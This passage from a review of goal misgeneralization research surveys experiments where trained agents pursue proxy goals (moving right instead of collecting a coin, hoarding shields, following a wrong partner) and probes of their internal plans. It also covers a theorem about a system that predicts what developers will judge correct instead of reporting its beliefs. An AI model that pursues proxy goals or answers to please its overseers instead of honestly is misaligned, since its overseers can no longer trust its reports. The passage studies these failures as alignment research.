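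An unnecessary detour loses the agent little reward. The agent still gets the full reward for every chest it opens before time runs out, but it gets it later. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward that arrives 100 steps late loses less than 10% of its value. Chasing the displayed keys loses far more, because the agent gets stuck and the remaining chests stay shut. Langosco and colleagues show that the average return was much lower in the test levels than in training, but they don't separate the effect of detours from the effect of getting stuck. Getting stuck looks partly like a capability failure, since the agent mistakes a display for objects in the maze.

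The behaviour also fits more than one description of the goal. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would mean the agent values the right things but pursues them in the wrong order. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which rebuilt the game in 2025, uses a proxy goal that gives reward for keys as well as chests. In that version, the proxy and true goals are hard to tell apart in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, because an agent pursuing the proxy collects keys a little too early but still goes on to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours and opens the chests late.

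A simple level could help separate these descriptions. The agent would start next to a chest, already holding a key, with a spare key at the far end of the maze. An agent that collects every key before opening any chest would leave the chest and go to the spare key. An agent that values keys and chests equally would open the chest first.

### How far the results reach

Langosco and colleagues chose each change with a particular proxy in mind, so these cases can't show how common wrong goals are either. Koch and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate that such failures exist but don't prove that they will occur in problems of interest. They think there are good arguments that the failures will occur, mainly because complex environments contain many proxies for any difficult goal.

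The agents also all learned with PPO, used the same basic type of network and played games from one collection. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined has 3.5 million weights, which is very small by current standards. Because these networks have no memory, an agent can't decide to go back for a coin that it has passed and can no longer see. An agent with a memory might do better, or it might learn a different proxy, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

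Even in CoinRun, the clearest of the four, the behaviour fits several proxy goals. In a level that ends in a solid wall, "move right", "reach the end of the level" and "go to a tall wall that faces left" all produce the same run. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that the agent isn't pursuing the coin. But predicting what the agent will do in a level with no end wall requires knowing which of the three goals it has learned. The team later tested this with a wall that the agent can pass through.

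Later work, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tries to predict from an agent's training what it will do in an environment it has never seen.

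## Does more information about the reward correct the wrong goal?

In CoinRun, nothing in training distinguished going right from going to the coin. An agent with more information about its reward might not learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe three agents that had such information and still pursued the wrong goal. The first had experienced in training which objects earn reward and which don't, the second received its own reward as an input while it acted, and the third never stopped learning. The first two did not recover, and the third could recover only because the damage it did was reversible.

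### Shields with no monsters left

The monster gridworld is a 14×14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent sees the whole board and the number of shields it holds. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield. Monsters chase the agent, sometimes moving twice in a turn. A collision gives a reward of −1 unless the agent holds a shield, in which case the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and then switch to apples.

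Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each length they trained ten agents for at least three billion steps each, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. The agents trained on 25 steps kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between the best policy and a constant preference for shields. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

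An agent rarely destroys all five monsters within 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes had hardly ever seen a board without monsters. They caused this distribution shift themselves by playing the same game well for longer than they had in training.

Shah and colleagues point out that training contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since apples earned reward and shields never did. A person could see this by reading the scoring rules, but the training algorithm works with returns. An agent that picks up a shield just before a monster catches it avoids losing a point, which raises its return, so the algorithm makes picking up shields more likely. To learn that shields are useless on a board without monsters, the agent has to play on such boards. The 100-step agents had the same reward function but more experience of boards without monsters, where the two goals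 call for different behaviour.

### A partner that goes the wrong way

The agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order did receive its reward as an input. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes its training. The first sphere the agent enters always gives a reward of 1. After that, the correct next sphere gives 1 and a wrong one gives −1. The agent isn't told the order, and with five spheres a random order is right one time in twelve, counting either direction around the cycle as correct. The agent has a memory, so in principle it could work out the order by trying spheres and observing the rewards.

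During training, an agent had the easier option of following a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, which earned the agent reward at each one. The partner vanished and reappeared at random during an episode, so an agent earned more if it remembered the route and could continue alone.

The researchers never rewarded the agent for following its partner, but they also trained the network to predict the partner's position relative to the agent. They switched this task off whenever the partner was hidden. Agents trained without the task ignored the partner and scored 0. Agents trained without a partner also scored 0, because they learned to avoid the spheres.

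Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere next and never disappears. The agent followed it, collected one penalty after another, and did far worse than a random policy. They had hoped the agent would begin to explore after the first penalty. They note that the agent could in principle easily have realized that it was visiting the wrong spheres, because it observed every penalty.

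Bhoopchand and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since the agent had only trained with near-perfect partners. During training, a penalty never meant that the partner was wrong, and usually meant that the agent had strayed from the partner's route and should follow more closely.

The agent may also have lacked the skill to find the order by itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues show an episode in which it can't solve the task because the partner is absent from the start. If the agent lacked that skill, its failure would be a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition.

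An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), shows a clearer case. The partner follows a correct route for 900 steps and then switches to an incorrect one. The agent still follows the partner to the wrong spheres, although it has had time to learn the correct route and can usually continue such a route alone when its partner disappears. Lack of skill is therefore a poor explanation for the agent's behavior, but we can't infer from a single illustrated episode how often this happens.

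### How the training kept the agent dependent

A simpler version of the agent did learn to use its reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained it in a small, empty world with four spheres, where it went through several stages. It learned to move around, then to follow its partner, and then to remember the route after the partner disappeared. Finally it learned to experiment. It tried out spheres, inferred the correct order within a single episode and then scored higher than its partner. The researchers tracked these stages with a measure of how much the agent gains from the partner:

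CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

CT stands for cultural transmission and E is the partner's score. A_full is the agent's score when the partner is present throughout, A_solo is its score when the partner is absent, and A_half is its score when the partner is present for only the first half. If the partner scores 20, an agent that can only follow scores 20, 0 and 10, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route perfectly scores 20, 0 and 20, so its CT is 1. An agent that works out the order for itself scores about 20 in all three cases, so its CT is about 0.

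The full agent trained on a curriculum that kept CT roughly between 0.75 and 0.85 by making tasks harder when CT rose above an upper threshold and easier when it fell below a lower one. According to the 2022 version, when such a curriculum adjusted only the size of the world, the agent no longer reached the stage of independence.

This agent's designers wanted it to imitate, and they adjusted its training to keep it learning from its partner. So although they didn't build it to demonstrate a wrong goal, it is only weak evidence that agents in general will ignore a reward they can observe.

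### An agent that never stops learning

In the tree gridworld, the agent earns 1 for each tree it chops down on a 10×10 board that starts with ten trees. There are no episodes and there is no separate test. The agent acts and learns in the same world indefinitely, with 256 copies of the world running at once to speed things up. When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step depends on the number left, n:

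chance = the larger of 0.000001 and 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

A new tree appears after about 3.5 steps when nine are standing, about 12 steps when one is left, and about a million steps when none are left.

At first the agent rarely manages to chop a tree, so the board stays nearly full. Chopping better increases its reward, and nothing in its experience teaches it to spare trees. Eventually it chops well enough to clear most of the 256 boards, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time. Then it learns to leave the trees alone when only one to three remain, and the forest recovers. By the end it chops readily when there are at least seven trees and hardly at all when there are fewer. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run and report that others show the same pattern.

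It seems more likely that the agent cleared the trees because it had not yet experienced the consequences of overcutting than because it valued immediate reward too highly, since its final policy came from the same reward and learning algorithm.

Recovery depends on a few trees growing back. On an empty board every action earns zero, so the algorithm has no differences in reward to learn from. But even if all 256 boards were empty, a tree would appear on one of them about every 3,900 steps on average. If the agent chops it immediately, the board is empty again, but if it happens to leave the tree standing, more trees grow and it earns more reward. The agent presumably learned restraint from these differences.

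When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cleared the trees and never recovered. The reward function was still correct and the agent was still learning, but after that it received only rewards of zero.

*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) tests a gentler version of continual learning. In a small grid, one coloured square gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1, and these rewards swap every 100,000 steps. The agent has no memory, so it can adapt only by updating its weights. After each swap, it has to start acting more randomly, discover which square now gives the positive reward, and settle on it. It goes for the wrong square for a while, but this does no lasting harm because there is always a rewarding square to find.

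### Reward as an input and reward as training

| Agent | Observes its reward | Still updates its weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster gridworld, trained on 25 steps | No | No | Keeps gathering shields |
| Spheres, with a wrong partner | Yes | No | Keeps following the partner |
| Tree gridworld | No | Yes | Clears the trees, recovers much later |
| Tree gridworld, no minimum regrowth | No | Yes | Clears the trees, never recovers |

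*Summarized from Shah and colleagues.*

Reward can affect an agent in two ways. During training, the algorithm uses it to change the weights, whether or not the agent can observe it. When the reward is an input to a fixed policy, it is another observation, like the colour of a sphere. The network's response to a penalty then depends on its weights, which it learned when a different response was best. If the sphere agent had continued training with the wrong partner, the same penalties would probably have trained it to stop following.

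Training makes a policy respond to an input only if responding improves its return. *Connect the Dots* (2026) proves a version of this for a problem with two actions and two contexts that the agent can observe. In context A, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In context B, the rewards are swapped.

If the two contexts are equally common, an agent that always takes action 1 averages 0.5, while one that responds to the context averages 0.6. If 90% of training is in context A, always taking action 1 averages 0.58, so responding to the context adds only 0.02. The paper proves that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm learns to use the context if training is sufficiently balanced, but that imbalance produces a fixed preference for one action. The sphere agent's training was extremely imbalanced, because its partner was never deliberately wrong.

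### Agents that do change course

Other agents do change their behaviour in response to rewards they observe. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes training an agent with a memory on many related tasks. Its policy takes in all the observations, actions and rewards so far in the episode. Each episode brings a new task, so the agent has to use early rewards to work out which actions lead to more reward. Its weights are fixed after training, but it can still adapt to a new task because the contents of its memory change. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or in-context reinforcement learning when the memory is the text or history the model receives as input.

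In *MELD* (2020), for example, an agent has to find a goal somewhere along a semicircle, using images and a reward that is zero except at the goal. It moves along the semicircle until it receives the reward, which takes 10 to 20 steps, and goes straight to the goal in the next episode. Unlike the sphere agent, it had no partner to follow, and the goal's location varied between tasks, so a policy that ignored the reward would have done badly in training.

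Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) went further in *Reward as Observation* and trained policies that receive only their past rewards and actions. One policy drives a simulated car. It can carry on as before while the reward stays high, but has to correct its steering when the reward drops. Sometimes it drifts away from the centre of the track to detect which way the reward changes, then corrects its course.

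These policies reached 95% of the performance of agents with full information when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole and 70% when driving. Changing the colours of the scene made almost no difference, since the policies couldn't see the scene. The driving policy also worked when the game changed from a flat view to a three-dimensional one. An agent that never sees colours can't learn to pursue a yellow object instead of the rewarded one.

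The method's limits would rule it out for many tasks. Someone has to compute the reward continuously while the agent is in use. The researchers also kept the controls and the reward function the same, and during training they pushed the policy towards the actions of an expert that could see. When the point-moving task had six dimensions instead of two, the policy got only 57% of the maximum reward.

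To correct the wrong goal, the reward also has to be informative nearly everywhere. In CoinRun it is zero until the agent touches the coin, so an agent that observed its reward would see the same zeros whether it was approaching the coin or had already run past it. Its first evidence of a mistake would come when it reached the far wall without receiving a reward. An agent with a memory could then turn back, but the CoinRun agent that Shah and colleagues trained had a memory and still typically ignored the coin.

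Adapting to a new task is also easier than abandoning a strategy that used to work. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) examines agents whose recent history contains obsolete or conflicting evidence, and notes that old examples can become wrong. The partner that switches to a wrong route after 900 steps creates this problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with unreliable partners as well as good ones, so the agent learns when to stop following.

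### Scored examples for language models

Language models can receive rewards as text. A program shows the model its earlier attempts at a task with a score for each, and the model tries again. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores matter by replacing them with reversed or random ones, or removing them. On two sets of programming problems and a set of simulated science tasks, a model improved over its unaided attempts nearly as much with false scores or no scores as with true ones.

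Six models then received the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem, with only the scores changed. True scores led to better results than both kinds of false scores and unaided attempts in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, the model improved with true scores but did at least as well with false ones, and in 213 it didn't improve with true scores. These counts somewhat understate the effect of the scores because ties count against it. For example, a model that solves a problem perfectly whatever the scores are can't do better with true ones.

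A further test measured how often one of the models repeated an attempt that it had been shown:

| What the model received | Repeated its worst attempt | Repeated its best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts, no scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts, true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |

*From Kwon and colleagues.*

When the model saw its earlier attempts without scores, it became more likely to repeat even the worst one. True scores helped, but it still repeated its worst attempt more than three times as often as when it saw only the problem. The sphere agent also copied what it was shown, despite evidence that this was wrong, though the models responded slightly to their scores. The models were small or mid-range, and Kwon and colleagues did not train them to use the scores. Agents like the one in *MELD* were trained to use reward, which may be why they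 respond to it much more strongly.

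## Do these agents have goals, or do they only behave as if they did?

So far, "the agent pursued the corner" has only described where the agent went. Such descriptions are easy to give, since we could also say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses this example, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The stone's supposed wish wouldn't explain why it falls along a curve, while Newton's laws predict the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that proposed moves in the go program AlphaGo is at the opposite extreme from the stone. It plays well even without searching ahead, and a description of its mechanism would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is very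 short.

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. Every system fits both descriptions to some degree, so they calculate which description makes its behaviour more probable.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. They start from a trajectory, τ, which is the record of what a policy observed and did, and calculate two probabilities:

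p_agent(τ) = sum over reward functions R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory, and the prior is each candidate's weight before anyone observes the behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the changed environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The reward function that is most probable given the behaviour, which can be found from the same numbers, is an estimate of the behavioural objective.

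In the calculation, an agent with a goal takes one of the best available moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The result is an average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so a few mistakes don't rule out a goal, but each one makes it less probable.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. Their devices respond only to their last move and to what is directly in front of them. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means the description fits the path better.

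| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

*Rounded from Orseau and colleagues.*

The fifth result depends on allowing agents to change their goal midway. If they can't, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and the same path looks as if a device produced it.

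### The calculation in a larger grid

Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid, where the possible goals were the accessible squares:

| Policy | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
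| Moves at random unless it meets its memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

*From Langosco and colleagues.*

The last column gives agents and devices equal prior probability:

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

The path of the policy that goes to the old position has a negative log-likelihood of 14.1 under the agent description, which is a probability of about 1 in 1.3 million, and 30 under the device description, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent description, so the policy is almost certainly an agent by this test. Since it also misses the goal, it meets the definition of goal misgeneralization.

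Neither description fits the broken policy well, but the device description fits better by 3 (72 versus 69). The path is therefore about 20 times (e³) more probable for a device than for an agent, so the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 0.05. The paper gives 0.0674 because 72 and 69 are rounded. The unrounded gap could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and a gap of 2.63 gives 0.0674.

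The researchers wrote these four policies by hand to imitate behaviour they had seen or expected, so the table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not how it would classify their trained networks. The CoinRun agent might be classified as a device, because "move right, and jump if something is in the way" resembles the rule about turning at walls, which was clearly a device in the smaller grid. But dodging moving monsters takes a more complicated rule, so the agent could be classified either way.

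### How much depends on the prior?

The number of possible goals hardly affects the classification in this grid. Doubling the list of goals halves the prior probability of each one, which adds only 0.69 to the agent figure if the extra goals explain nothing. The list would have to be about 8 million times longer before the policy that goes to the old position looked as much like a device as an agent. The classification of the broken policy is less certain, because an observer who initially thought agents more than about 20 times as likely as devices would classify it as an agent too.

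The choice of devices matters more. In the larger grid, a device responds only to the kind of square in front of it, so it cannot track its position and is bad at heading for a fixed square. If devices could also use their row and column, one of them would list the correct step for every square and reproduce the path exactly. The result would then depend on how much the prior penalizes such a long list.

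Orseau and colleagues also consider the widest possible set of devices, which is all computer programs, and give shorter programs more weight. One of these programs consists of a planner and a goal, so it does whatever an agent with that goal would do. The device description can therefore be worse than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of the planner's code, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and call it a subjective probability.

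Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. One way to estimate p(τ | R) for a deep network would be to train many networks on R and measure how often they produce τ, but Langosco and colleagues call this intractable in practice. At about 30 hours of training per agent, training just one agent for each of 1,000 candidate reward functions would take one graphics processor more than three years, and estimating each probability would require more than one agent.

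### A definition without priors

Shah and colleagues avoid this calculation. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if we can view the model as doing some task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, meaning that it needs only a little tuning to do it well, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one.

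Every agent would meet the third condition if any task counted, because every agent is excellent at the task of doing exactly what it does. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues therefore require a "non-trivial" task on which the model scores close to the best possible, though they don't define "non-trivial".

Their definition also covers systems that have no reward function. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknown values. Each example showed the model asking for both values and then giving the answer. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked what 6 was before answering. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

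Many people would call the model's pointless questions a habit, but they fit the definition, which doesn't require an internal goal. That definition may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the model will ask such questions.

### One agent with two objectives

Both definitions treat the policy as a single thing with a single goal, but the CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different things.

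Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's prediction of future reward on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the prediction. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they say the coin might matter somewhat.

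If the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, it would stop at the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training.

This result is strong evidence against "go to the wall" as the actor's goal. The researchers conclude that the goal is "move right". "Reach the far end of the level" also seems possible to me, since the agent still had room to go right beyond the wall.

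One agent can contain two objectives, even though the actor and critic share the layers that process the image. Once training ends, the critic has no effect on what the agent does. The actor never needed to learn to stop at the wall, because in training the wall was solid and the episode ended at the coin. The critic's output is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do, although it looks like the closest thing to a written record of the agent's objective. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch between actor and critic could lead to the wrong goal even when the critic has learned to value the right thing.

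### Inside the maze network

Researchers can also look for a goal inside the network. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 5×5 region. A layer about halfway through the network represents the maze as 128 grids of 16×16 activations, which are numbers that, unlike the weights, change with each image. By inspecting the grids, the researchers found 11 with high values at the cheese's position.

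They then tested whether the agent used these grids. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the 11 grids with the corresponding ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect the agent's choice mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

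When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 grids worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry information about where the cheese is.

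Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains goal representations that they can redirect. That is fair if "goal" means the place the agent is heading for. But their edits have much the same effect as putting cheese in a new place. They change where the cheese seems to be, but not the network's tendency to approach it, just as moving a pin on your map could send you to the wrong café without changing your desire for coffee.

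In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the agent's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference while the agent was choosing a move. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar adjustment for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. Both adjustments still worked when applied together, which suggests that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are partly separate in this network. However, adding the cheese adjustment didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner adjustment didn't make it avoid the corner.

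### Plans for pushing boxes

An agent has more reason to look ahead in the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has a memory and runs through its layers three times before each move, but nobody built a planning procedure or a model of the game into it.

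The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network were using the time to improve a plan.

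They also changed the agent's plans by editing its activations. In 200 levels that offered a short route and a long one, edits to the last layer that favoured the long route made the agent take it in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits of a similar size. In levels where the choice was how to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so in the successful attempts it still got the boxes to the targets, but by a different plan.

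*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how another network of the same design forms its plans. Some of its grids of activations mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. The network extends routes a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and stops at obstacles. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing what 59 of these grids had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 remaining grids cut it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same main components in four other trained networks.

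The researchers say this network settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. A mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They also found that the network doesn't use the training reward to choose between plans. That reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a plan's value should fall as its route gets longer, but the activations that represent the plan don't fall with route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

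Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference from the training reward benign because the agent still generally prefers short routes. They think the critic probably does track length, by counting the squares in the plan. If so, the actor and critic differ here too, but this time the critic is closer to the training reward.

These experiments are much better evidence for something like a goal than a record of the agent's moves, because they show that the network represents future steps, rejects routes that fail and acts on the one that remains. But its plans start at targets because its weights respond to how targets look, so the experiments don't show what it would pursue if that appearance no longer marked the rewarded squares. We also can't conclude much about agents in general from one puzzle. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second game and in a different kind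 of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Many goals, one behaviour

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some differences between them are harmless. If we double every reward, the best policy stays the same, so we don't need to know which version an agent is pursuing. Other differences matter but show up only in situations we haven't tried, as with the coin and the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues take this distinction from Amin and Singh.

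New situations can reveal important differences, as the permeable wall did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must have full information and be able to design the agent's environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents, according to the paper. The small game-playing agents in this report don't meet them either, since they sometimes die or get stuck.

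Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather by rewarding the answers they judge correct. One system might report what it believes, while another predicts which answer the developers would judge correct. If the developers' judgements are always right during training, both systems earn full reward. The paper proves that no training method whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee the honest system. It doesn't show that the predicting system is likely. The theorem is about training rather than diagnosis, but an observer who has only the answers from training can't tell the two systems apart either.

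Looking inside a network doesn't necessarily settle whether it has a goal. For *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier failed. They argue that networks can realize the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

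This is a good reason not to expect a general-purpose goal detector that works on raw weights. But those networks only sorted points into groups, and the studies of mazes and Sokoban instead examined an agent's activations while it was acting, then changed them and observed what the agent did.

That last step matters because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes identified the current subgoal in a network trained on recorded behaviour in a gridworld, with about 50% accuracy in the later layers. That alone doesn't show that the subgoal affects what the network does next. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had partly relied on activations that were only correlated with the plan. When the researchers tried to redirect the agent's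 own movements, edits based on those probes worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the grids they had identified.

Whether these agents "have goals" depends on both the agent and the definition. A tendency to move right, together with the skill to survive, would explain what the CoinRun agent did at the permeable wall. But any good explanation of the Sokoban agent's moves has to mention the targets, because its plans begin there.

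## Why does training produce one goal rather than another?

In CoinRun's training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same return, so the reward can't explain why the agents learned to go right. Researchers call a task underspecified when several different solutions do equally well on the training data. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some of those solutions rather than others. People have inductive biases too. Most people who see 2, 4, 6 expect 8 next, although many rules that produce those three numbers would continue with a different one.

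### What ambiguous training can't rule out

Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma about this. They call training ambiguous between the rewarded goal and a second goal if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. They call the second goal substantially divergent if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for it does very badly on the rewarded goal.

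The lemma applies when training is ambiguous between the rewarded goal and a substantially divergent one, and the training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training situations. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other situations.

The proof considers an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly in every situation. In the training situations, the best policies for the wrong goal are also the best ones for the rewarded goal, so this agent earns as much reward as any agent could. The method may therefore produce this agent, even though it does very badly on the rewarded goal in the situation where the goals diverge.

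The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that the training method may produce any optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues define this assumption in terms of what the developers know, so the lemma means that developers who know nothing about their method's inductive bias can't rule out an agent that learns the wrong goal. It doesn't give the probability of that outcome, which could be tiny or close to 1 depending on the bias.

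The lemma also requires exact ambiguity, so it doesn't strictly cover Keys and Chests, where an agent that wanted keys for their own sake would have lost a little discounted reward in training by collecting them too early. A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers training in which levels that distinguish the goals are present but rare.

### Two conditions that are not enough

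Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new situation. An agent that scored well in training was pursuing something that correlated with the reward there. If everything that correlated with the reward in training still does in the new situation, the agent's goal can't misgeneralize.

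These conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But they don't guarantee that an agent will learn the wrong goal. Both conditions held for all the competent agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line, yet several had no preference for the yellow gem.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the goal an agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features, or on features that the network picks up readily. It may also be denser, giving the agent feedback more often.

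Langosco and colleagues use human evolution as an example of density. Evolution selects for descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. A person eats several times a day but has children at most a few times in a lifetime, so food gives far more frequent feedback. They also cite a 2010 paper by Singh and others, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

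*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, offers a possible reason why training would favor simple goals. In a network with only three weights, each combination of weights is a point in three-dimensional space. If a simple goal requires one weight to have a particular value, the networks that pursue it form a surface in that space. If a more complicated goal fixes two weights, the networks that pursue it form only a line. A training algorithm that searches the space is more likely to reach the surface than the line. The post presents this explanation as a guess and doesn't test it.

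One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things probably matters more than the size of the region of suitable weights. Suppose an agent trains on one task and then masters another. The first task should still affect the agent if learning order matters, but should make little difference if only the size of the region does.

### Choices that training never rewarded

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young studied agents with this kind of history. The agents move around an 8×8 maze, which they see as a 128×128-pixel image. Each training goal is a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step.

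The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, for 3 million steps each. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108. They left blue out of the second stage because they expected blue goals to give the same results as red ones, since red and blue each occupy a single colour channel in the image.

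These are the agents that showed fairly consistent preferences in 276 test environments, although they had never practised choosing between two goals. The test objects included a new colour, green, and two new shapes. To score each object, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If A scores 400 points more than B, the agent reaches A first ten times as often as it reaches B first. A single score per object can only work if the agent's preferences are consistent. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose a cross over a ring, a ring over a plus and a plus over a cross.

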